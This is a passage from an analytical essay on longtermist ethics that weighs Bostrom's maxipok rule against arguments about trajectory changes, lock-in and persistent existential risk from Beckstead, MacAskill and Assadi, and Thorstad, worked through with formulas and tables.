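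People who want to prevent extinction for other reasons may count different outcomes as extinction. Mogensen suggests that someone who values humanity as something to conserve will want our descendants to resemble us in mind and body, and might see radically alien descendants as the end of humanity. Someone who wants good values to govern the future could accept very strange descendants, as long as they changed for the right reasons. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick himself leaves open what the survival of humanity means.

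These differences matter most if artificial superintelligence kills everyone. Torres (2025) examines that case in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, and distinguishes people who think only the way extinction happens can be bad, people who think extinction also involves a further loss, and people who think it would be better if we died out. All three groups can condemn the killing. But for a total utilitarian, the further loss depends on what the machines do next, and it could be small if they went on to lead good lives.

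A total utilitarian may even have to prefer a future of digital people to one of biological people. Newberry estimates that the Sun could support about 10,000 times as many digital people as biological ones. If digital lives would be as good as ours, a civilisation that settled every star but chose to remain biological forever would achieve only a ten-thousandth of the value it could have. A total utilitarian would have to consider that almost as bad as extinction, and it would be hard to deny that it was an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

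## Is avoiding catastrophe enough, or does the quality of the future matter too?

If humanity permanently achieved only half of its potential, a total utilitarian would regret the loss of a vast number of good lives, but Bostrom would probably not call it an existential catastrophe. His definition covers only the permanent and *drastic* loss of potential. In his 2013 paper, he counts "flawed realisation" as an existential catastrophe, in which a civilisation develops advanced technology but uses it poorly. The future has to be "dismally" flawed, which he defines as achieving only a small part of the value that was possible. He gives no percentage, but half is more than a small part.

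Maxipok is the rule that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The 2003 paper contains the same instruction, "Minimize existential risk!", and the calculation that supports it. In 2002, Bostrom described maxipok as a kind of "satisficing" rule. It treats any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe as good enough and ignores how much better some of those outcomes are than others.

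The 2003 calculation compares the probability of settlement with its date and treats every year after settlement as equally good. Suppose we let quality vary as well. The expected value of the future is then

p × q × (T − D),

where p is the probability of settlement, q the average value of a year, T the number of usable years and D the delay. With a billion usable years, raising q permanently by 1% is worth a delay of 9.9 million years. A small lasting improvement in quality therefore beats speed about as decisively as a small cut in risk does. Bostrom's reasoning puts safety ahead of speed, but it gives no reason to put safety ahead of quality.

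Bostrom recognised in 2013 that even slight inefficiencies add up to a huge loss if they persist for billions of years. He thought it might be well worth accepting lower welfare for a while to make slightly better use of resources in the long run.

### Beckstead's amendment

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, breaks Bostrom's reasoning into six steps:

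1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomical.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomical.
3. If so, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by amounts that aren't ridiculously small.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are right, what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.
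6. So what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead challenges only step 5. He agrees that extinction would be far worse than a slight flaw in our social norms, but argues that the worst problem isn't always the one where more effort does the most good. The value of more effort also depends on how many people are already working on a problem and how much difference more people would make. He therefore replaces "reduce existential risk" in the last three steps with "change our development trajectory".

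Beckstead uses "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the future unfolds, such as a set of graphs of wealth, technology and happiness over time. Thomas Edison mainly made the light bulb arrive sooner, since somebody else would have invented it later if he had not. The people who wrote the US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have produced a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to amend. Beckstead calls this kind of lasting effect a trajectory change. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, and saving a much-loved species of dolphin would be a very small one.

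The Constitution has lasted for centuries, which is far less than billions of years. Beckstead accepts that later generations can usually fix the problems we leave them. But if their values have changed, they may not notice the problem, and if everyone has adopted a bad standard, replacing it may be more trouble than it's worth.

He thinks his amendment favours broad work, such as improving education, science and political institutions, because nobody can predict which small changes will last. This unpredictability also weakens his case, since it may be just as hard to predict whether the changes will do good or harm.

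Bostrom replied by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his post. Bostrom said that one can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until all that remains is "maximize expected good" and the analytic philosopher can rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". He pointed out that many trajectory changes already count as existential risks, because the term covers getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He also said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they are spread evenly in between. Extinction is fairly all-or-nothing, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time.

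He conceded that global values and coordination might vary continuously and have correspondingly continuous effects on the long-run outcome. He also granted that maxipok doesn't require direct methods like asteroid defence, because indirect work may reduce existential risk more.

Beckstead answered that the argument works only for someone highly confident that good civilisations converge. A year later, in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) said that maxipok "will not always give you the right answer", and listed trajectory changes that are less than drastic among the possible exceptions.

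### When maxipok picks the worse option

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, separate the good an action does by preventing catastrophe from the good it does by improving the futures that avoid catastrophe. Let x be the action and b a baseline in which we waste the time or money we could have spent on it. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Each has a subscript for the choice we make, so Pₓ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if we do x. If we count a catastrophe as zero, the gain from doing x is

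PₓKₓ − P_bK_b = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The term (Pₓ − P_b)K_b is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the surviving futures better. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

MacAskill and Assadi then imagine that terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future in which humanity survives would otherwise be worth 1, the expected value without the government is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and with it 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. The government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05. Following maxipok would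 mean choosing the world government, although it lowers the future's expected value.

In this example, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. Under maxipok, any reduction in extinction risk would justify the government, even if it destroyed 40% of the future's value, as long as a 40% loss didn't count as drastic.

One could defend maxipok by denying that such intermediate losses are likely. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. On this view, the value humanity adds to the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and one at some high level, and nothing we do can move it outside them. If differences within each cluster are also small, we can do a lot of good only by making the high cluster more likely.

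### Would good civilisations end up in the same place?

Bostrom's suggestion about convergence would support Dichotomy. Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls everything. He might learn what is morally best and not care, or he might avoid learning it because he doesn't want his goals to change.

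A more optimistic argument starts from the fact that people get tired of spending on themselves. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what she spends on herself and y what she spends on doing good. Each extra unit of x adds less to f than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about the same amount to g. If f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is only y/1,000, she will spend her first 1,000 units on herself and everything after that on doing good. With a million units, 99.9% goes to doing good, although she cares about it very little. If people in the future are immensely rich, even weak moral motives might direct nearly all their resources.

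But some selfish desires don't fade either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will be satisfied once she is, but if millions of people want this, their combined demand has no limit. People can also spend money on mistaken moral goals, such as MacAskill and Assadi's example of building endless temples to a favourite god.

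One reader suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, might come to agree as they share evidence, which would make their futures more alike. Sharing evidence wouldn't bring agreement between someone who cares about chickens and someone who cares about cows, because no fact settles their dispute. Everyone could also agree and be mistaken, which would support Dichotomy but make the "good" cluster we aim for much worse.

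### Does value have a ceiling?

Dichotomy might also hold because a near-best future is easy to reach. On a bounded version of total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where v₁ to vₙ are people's levels of wellbeing, and f always rises but never passes some limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such function. It gives a total wellbeing of 3 a value of 0.995 and a total of 3,000 a value of almost exactly 1, so a future with a thousand times as much wellbeing is hardly any better.

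MacAskill and Assadi grant that this has some intuitive appeal. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with a flourishing natural world and hardly any suffering. They can't think of any future so good that they would give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A total utilitarian would take that gamble if the better future were vast enough. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster could hold a trillion times as many biological people as the common-sense utopia.

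The ceiling must be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close already, or humanity would gain little by surviving. A large background population also matters, as it does for average utilitarianism, because we could then change the total only slightly. A curved function is almost straight over a short stretch, so someone who believed in a ceiling would act much like someone who didn't.

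They also doubt that badness has a floor. If a hell with ten times as many victims is about ten times as bad, we should replace a guaranteed smaller hell with a gamble between the larger hell and a painless end only if the painless end has a more than 90% chance. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 0.1, which is backwards.) If badness has no floor, bad futures don't cluster near zero, and we could do a lot of good by making one of them less bad.

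### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Even without convergence or a ceiling, futures could be dichotomous if the best way of using resources were vastly better than every likely alternative. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". For a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, it might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule. The future would then be enormously good if civilisation made valorium, and anything else it made would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

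They call this claim Extremity of the Best. Their precise version is that likely uses of resources that have positive value but fall well short of the best are, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the best ones. Even if most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, this claim doesn't follow, because people can deliberately produce rare arrangements, as General Motors does when it turns car parts into cars.

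The evidence comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described a similar bliss before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that some experiences are far stronger than ordinary ones, though a factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand. But sensations such as brightness and loudness increase roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so adding more of a good thing may produce little extra pleasure.

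MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. If the best possible experience were much more than a thousand times as good as those moments, the second option would be better. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are better, or at least not clearly worse. But we didn't evolve to be as happy as possible, so other minds might have pleasures we can't imagine, and they remain agnostic about Extremity of the Best.

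### Divided resources and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi think Dichotomy would be doubtful even if the best uses of resources were far better than the rest, because different groups might control different parts of space. If groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. People could raise this share slightly by giving better values more influence before settlement begins. This would not prevent an existential catastrophe, but it could still be worth a great deal.

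One reader replied that if there were very many groups, their differences would average out and most surviving futures would be about equally good. That is right, but how good those futures are would still depend on what each group is likely to do. Suppose each group independently has a 30% chance of making valorium. With two equal groups, the future achieves none of its potential 49% of the time, half of it 42% of the time, and all of it 9% of the time. With 10,000 equal groups, it nearly always achieves between 29% and 31%. Raising each group's chance to 33% would then increase the value of nearly every surviving future by about a tenth.

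We should also be unsure about convergence, ceilings and the value of valorium, and if we average a distribution that has two clusters with one that is spread out, the result isn't dichotomous. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that this argument is too quick, because more might be at stake if Dichotomy is true. Suppose we give a 10% probability to a theory that supports Dichotomy and makes the best futures 100 times as valuable as rival theories do. That theory then accounts for over 90% of the expected value, so we should act almost as if it were true.

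This reply requires a way to compare values across moral theories, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. MacAskill and Assadi consider five methods. None of them makes the best futures better if value has a reasonably low ceiling, but two do if Extremity of the Best is true. The problem with those two is that they would make our decisions depend on ever more extreme theories. If we favour a theory because valorium is a thousand times as good as other things on that theory, we should favour even more a theory on which it is 100,000 times as good, unless we consider the second theory at least a hundred times less likely. We know too little to be that confident, and the same applies to a theory with a factor of ten billion.

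### Would anything short of catastrophe last?

Someone could accept all of this and still defend a focus on catastrophe by arguing that extinction is permanent, while other effects fade as dictatorships fall and values change. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this argument would support maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. That rule would give us no reason to work on making AI safe, because an AI that wiped out humanity and built its own civilisation would satisfy it.

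They also expect some lesser changes to last. They use the term *lock-in* for civilisation entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and check their current goals against the originals. Space settlement could make the first division of territory permanent, because the distance between stars may make a star system easier to defend than to attack. Earlier events could also matter. A dictator who takes power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and then get AGI in time to stay in power forever.

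One reader doubted that AGI would preserve anyone's values so well. An AGI would keep learning, and new evidence could change its plans or even the meaning of the concepts in its goals. Backups would protect its code, but it would still have to work out how to apply an old constitution to situations nobody had foreseen.

If lock-in is possible, we could try to delay it or improve what gets locked in. MacAskill and Assadi suggest temporarily banning claims to resources in space, making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and spreading control over AGI among several countries and companies. They want longtermists to consider any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, whether or not it threatens an existential catastrophe.

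### Did anyone hold the view they attack?

Some readers objected that *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a stronger principle than Bostrom's. MacAskill and Assadi test the claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible impact on existential risk. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails. One reader argued that critics should show that people would do more good by following some other rule, and that MacAskill and Assadi hadn't done this.

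This defends maxipok well but the 2003 maxim less well, because Bostrom didn't qualify the maxim in that way. A utilitarian who takes the maxim literally will sometimes choose the world government unless something close to Dichotomy is true.

The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lock-ins that would predictably take us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. This seems plausible for a lasting dictatorship or a civilisation that mistreats most of its digital minds, but less so for a somewhat unfair division of space, where the loss could be of any size.

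Another reader thought maxipok was easier for rivals to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, had offered a similar sample question, asking whether any way of improving the future has moral support as wide as preventing extinction does. If not, some attempts to improve the future could start conflicts that make catastrophe more likely.

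### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, tries to estimate how much we could gain by improving the future. The expected value of the future is roughly

S × F,

where S ("surviving") is the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future this century, and F ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future if we do. He measures F as a percentage of the "best feasible future", which he defines as one better than 99.99% of the futures we might get.

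Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Removing all the risk would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. The table shows the same comparison for other estimates.

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
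|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |

In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill said that the 20% risk is illustrative and that his own estimate is a little lower. He added that the risk covers all near-worthless futures, not just extinction.

The future's value could be low even if humanity does most things fairly well. The essays treat that value as a product of several factors, so if there are ten and we achieve 80% on each, we get only 11% of the possible value. One critic objected that a product of factors between zero and one can't be negative, whereas humanity might do more harm than good, for example by spreading suffering wild animals through space.

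The ratios also depend heavily on how good we think the best feasible future is. If we learned that it was ten times as good as we had thought, but expected no more from our own future, F would fall from 10% to 1%. The ratio would rise from 36 to 396 because we would have more to gain in theory, even though we had found no new way to gain it.

*Better Futures* sets a low threshold for survival, treating a future as near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A future that achieves 5% of what was possible therefore counts as survival, although Bostrom might well call it dismally flawed. Some of what MacAskill calls improving flourishing would count as reducing existential risk under Bostrom's definition.

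MacAskill gives a further reason, which he credits to the economist Philip Trammell, to think that preventing catastrophe does less good than it seems to. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and F is 19%. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and F is 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as before. But if we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, so the future we save is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would then gain 0.38%, rather than 2%.

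MacAskill also estimates how neglected and how tractable each kind of work is. Most people have a strong reason to support safety because they don't want to die. He calculates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people care as much about how distant stars will be used. He guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. For example, a foundation can by itself stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, but rules about space or the rights of AI systems generally require governments to agree.

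He estimates that the difference in scale is about a factor of 100. Multiplied together, his three estimates imply that work on flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival, but he concludes only that it is at least comparable in value. That caution seems right, since he admits that tractability is the least certain of the three estimates and where his case is most likely to fail. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* goes further, arguing that additional work on making good futures better does more good than additional work on existential risk.

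The critic who objected to the product of factors also questioned whether we can predict the effects of this work. A space treaty signed today might block a better one that superintelligence could later help us write. Making people immortal might keep bad leaders in power, or it might give people time to become wise. MacAskill argues that AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago and became tractable after people spent years working on it. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because researchers can test safety methods on existing AI systems, and nobody can check whether a treaty has improved the next billion years.

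MacAskill proposes that we aim for "viatopia" rather than choose a particular ideal future now. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Bostrom suggested something similar in his email to Beckstead, where he wrote that a promising aim for everyone would be a civilisation that we could trust to resolve moral uncertainty well, and to find compromises where it couldn't. Both could therefore support much of the same work. But viatopia requires diversity and open options as well as safety, so aiming for it would give us a reason to reject the world government that maxipok recommends.

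## Is the expected future still vast if risk never goes away?

Bostrom's 2003 calculation includes the chance that humanity never settles space, but not the chance that it settles space and then dies out. He weighs a few years of delay against the billions of years that galaxies last, which makes sense only if a settled civilisation would survive for a good part of that time. He neither states nor defends this assumption. If existential risk stays high, our descendants will probably die out long before the stars burn out, and preventing a catastrophe this century will save far fewer lives than the stars could support.

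In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad works out how much difference this makes. He grants total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument. He addresses people who believe both that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value, and he argues that the first belief undermines the second.

### A future with constant risk

Thorstad starts with a Simple Model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. We get a century's value only if we survive to the end of it, so the expected value of the future is

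v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we get this century's v and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

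fr × v/r = fv.

If every century carries the same risk, halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected future, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of survival more, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century, however long the stars burn. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a hundredth of a life.

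Pessimism about risk weakens the case for safety more when we measure cuts in percentage points. A one-point cut is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is five years' worth of value when the risk is 20% per century and fifty years' worth when it is 2%.

Constant risk also reduces the advantage of safety over speed, because it works like a discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that economists have derived exponential discounting both from a constant chance of individual death and from extinction risk. Suppose the risk is 20% a century whether or not humanity has settled space. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% makes us 1.25% more likely to reach settlement. Delaying settlement by about five and a half years cancels that gain, because we might die out while we wait. For the same cut to justify a delay of ten million years, the risk in each later century would have to be no more than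 about one in eight million.

### Growing value and lasting protection

Future centuries may be worth more than this one. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one, if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, or to the square or cube of that number.

| Growth in value | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
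|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth can make safety astronomically valuable, but only at low levels of risk. If the risk is 20%, humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy much of the growth.

All these curves start slowly, but space settlement might raise value suddenly. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's paper, suggested a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, and Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered one. By Newberry's figures, the Solar System could support about 10¹³ times as many digital lives per century as the Earth could support biological ones. Suppose we reach that level after ten centuries and the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Cutting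 this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 100 billion times as much as the present century. If we take a hundred centuries to get there, the cut is worth about 200 times as much as the present century, and if we take two hundred, it is worth barely more than the original 0.1.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) similarly argues, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, that a space civilisation that destroys itself after 10,000 years could still create enormous value first, especially if it included many happy digital minds. The stakes can therefore be large even if risk persists, but they then depend heavily on how soon settlement happens, which Bostrom thought hardly mattered.

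Our actions might also make later centuries safer. If we cut the risk in every century by a fraction f, the Simple Model puts the gain at

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

Cutting a risk of 20% per century by 10% leaves 18% and raises the value of the future by five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% leaves 2% and raises the value from four centuries to 49. That gain of 45 centuries is modest for an institution that would have to keep working for as long as humanity exists.

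### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks pessimists can best defend the astronomical value of safety by claiming that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that civilisations enter when they invent technologies able to destroy them. Some perish, and others survive by learning to limit what they do.

Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, with risk r in each, after which the risk falls permanently to a lower level, r_l. Reaching safety is worth V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

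fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first part covers the perilous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous ones and by the value of the safe future. The table shows the results for a 10% cut when the perilous risk is 20%, again measured in present centuries.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
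|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

In the text of his draft, Thorstad mistakenly gives the value for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% as 160 centuries. The correct figure is 16, which appears in his table and follows from the formula. A value of 160 requires a later risk of 0.01%.

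For the expected future to be vast, the perilous period must be short and real safety must follow it. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should do a great deal to improve it. The second has less than one chance in 10³⁵ of surviving the year, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

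### What could end the danger?

Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Technology will presumably become more powerful still, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. Besides the economic argument that rich societies will spend heavily on safety, Thorstad considers wisdom and space settlement as possible reasons.

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes it will mature by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as patience and unity. Thorstad doubts that these virtues could reduce risk by a factor of thousands. If the government of a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone on Earth, safety might matter twenty times as much to it, because it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters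 would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity leaves out rivalry. A united humanity would also have nobody to race against or fight, which could reduce risk by more than a factor of twenty. But Thorstad is right that hoping for wisdom is not enough to show that the danger will almost disappear, or do so within a few centuries.

Space settlement would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural risks over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all risks. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI could take over the Earth and then lose to "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He accepts that the distances between stars might protect our remote descendants, but expects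 that protection to be many millennia away.

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that some settlers would deliberately cut off contact with everyone else, partly to keep out dangerous AI and ideologies. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. One commenter answered that an AI that could wipe out the Earth could probably reach the settlements too, since a present-day spacecraft takes only ten years to get to Pluto. Another feared that each new colony would add another place where somebody might create something that could destroy them all, such as self-replicating robots.

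Whether the expected future is still vast depends on how much of their risk the settlements share. If ten settlements each face an independent 20% risk of dying out per century, the chance that all ten die out in the same century is about one in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of something that kills everyone everywhere, the total risk is at least 1%, no matter how many settlements there are. And if each settlement has an independent one-in-a-million chance per century of creating something that kills everyone, the chance that at least one of a million settlements does so is 63% per century.

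In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. He leaves it out because he thinks it raises too many questions for a single paper. This is a large omission, since people who worry about AI often rely on the argument. Carl Shulman thinks that if civilisation survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, partly because AI with the right goals would block threats from AI with the wrong ones.

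A report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, posted on the EA Forum, lists 18 premises that this case may need. They include the claims that misaligned AI poses a serious threat now, that aligned AI could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved, and that the future will be good. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 15%. At 75% each, it would be about 0.6%. The researchers think it is reasonable to have a low credence in the whole case.

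They also say that some of the premises may be unnecessary. Several are about how dangerous AI is today, and another is total utilitarianism, which Bostrom's intended reader already accepts. Someone could therefore think the premises are unlikely to all be true and still see a fair chance that AI will bring humanity lasting safety.

### Three corrections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines published estimates of how much good safety work does. One comes from Bostrom's scenario of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, in which reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The reduction has to apply to the cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk could be no higher than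 about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists estimate this century's risk at 15% to 20%, which is about 100,000 times higher.

We have little control over what later generations do. If our generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Thorstad describes this as a coordination problem in which no generation can punish a later one for being careless.

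His first correction depends on the assumption of constant risk. If humanity has a 10% chance of being permanently safe after this century, cutting this century's risk by one in ten million is enough to cut the cumulative risk by about one in 100 million.

The second mistake is to ignore the dangers that a project doesn't address. Thorstad's example is the $250 billion biosecurity plan that also appears in *Axiological Cluelessness*. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who proposed it, assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. The table shows the cost of saving a year of life under one of their three estimates, which puts the risk of biological extinction at 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century.

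| Calculation | Total risk 1% per century | Total risk 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ignoring other risks | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| Biological risk falls by 1% in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Biological risk falls by 1% in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

At a total risk of 1%, the first correction makes no difference, because humanity lasts about a hundredth as long as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed but the plan protects it for about a hundred centuries instead of one. If the plan works for just one century, it costs less than the top health charities' $100 per year of life only if the highest estimate of biological risk (0.5% to 2% per century) is right and the total risk is near 1%. At a total risk of 20%, it costs $250 to $1,000 per year of life even on that estimate.

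The third mistake is to estimate how many people the Earth or the stars *could* support, as Bostrom and others do, instead of asking, as demographers do, how many there are likely to be. Worldwide, women had more than five children on average in 1965, but about 2.3 by 2022. In most developed countries, the average has been low enough for decades that the population would eventually shrink without immigration. Thorstad reports that demographers are fairly confident the world's population will peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion, then fall.

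Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Each generation would be about four-fifths the size of the one before, so all the later generations together would be only about four times as large as the first. The same sum makes a future with a 20% risk of extinction per century worth four centuries, but here the future is small even with no risk of extinction. MacAskill estimated 5 × 10¹⁶ lives for 500 million years on Earth, roughly two million times as many.

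Thorstad gives three reasons to doubt that groups with many children will come to dominate the population: fertility is falling even in those groups, children don't reliably inherit their parents' norms, and the process would take many centuries. But many centuries are a short time in this debate, and sixty years of falling fertility is weak evidence about the next million years. Still, the decline shows that we can't assume humanity will fill the available space.

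If population is the limiting factor, disasters short of extinction may also cause astronomical losses. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Alexandrie and Eden note that in standard economic models, a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion makes the population permanently smaller. A war that destroys factories could therefore do much more long-term harm than an equally deadly pandemic. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Chappell (2025) thinks we should take this possibility seriously even though the model is probably wrong, and doubts that anyone can extrapolate standard population models past the invention of artificial wombs.

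Digital minds might not follow human population trends either. Thorstad notes that people could program them to value expansion, which would make them much more likely than humans to fill the available space. A total utilitarian might then care more about the safety of digital populations than of human ones.

Thorstad also revises the model of space settlement in Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In the original model, humanity starts to expand in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, and each settled star adds 5% of the value of the Earth. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on a sure gain of 10,000 years of healthy life. Preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century.

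Thorstad supposes instead that each colony spends a thousand years filling up before it sends anyone to the next star, five light years away. Expansion is then twenty times slower, and the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century. At Tarsney's original threshold, the sure gain is now 500 times as valuable as preventing extinction.

### Must risk stay constant?

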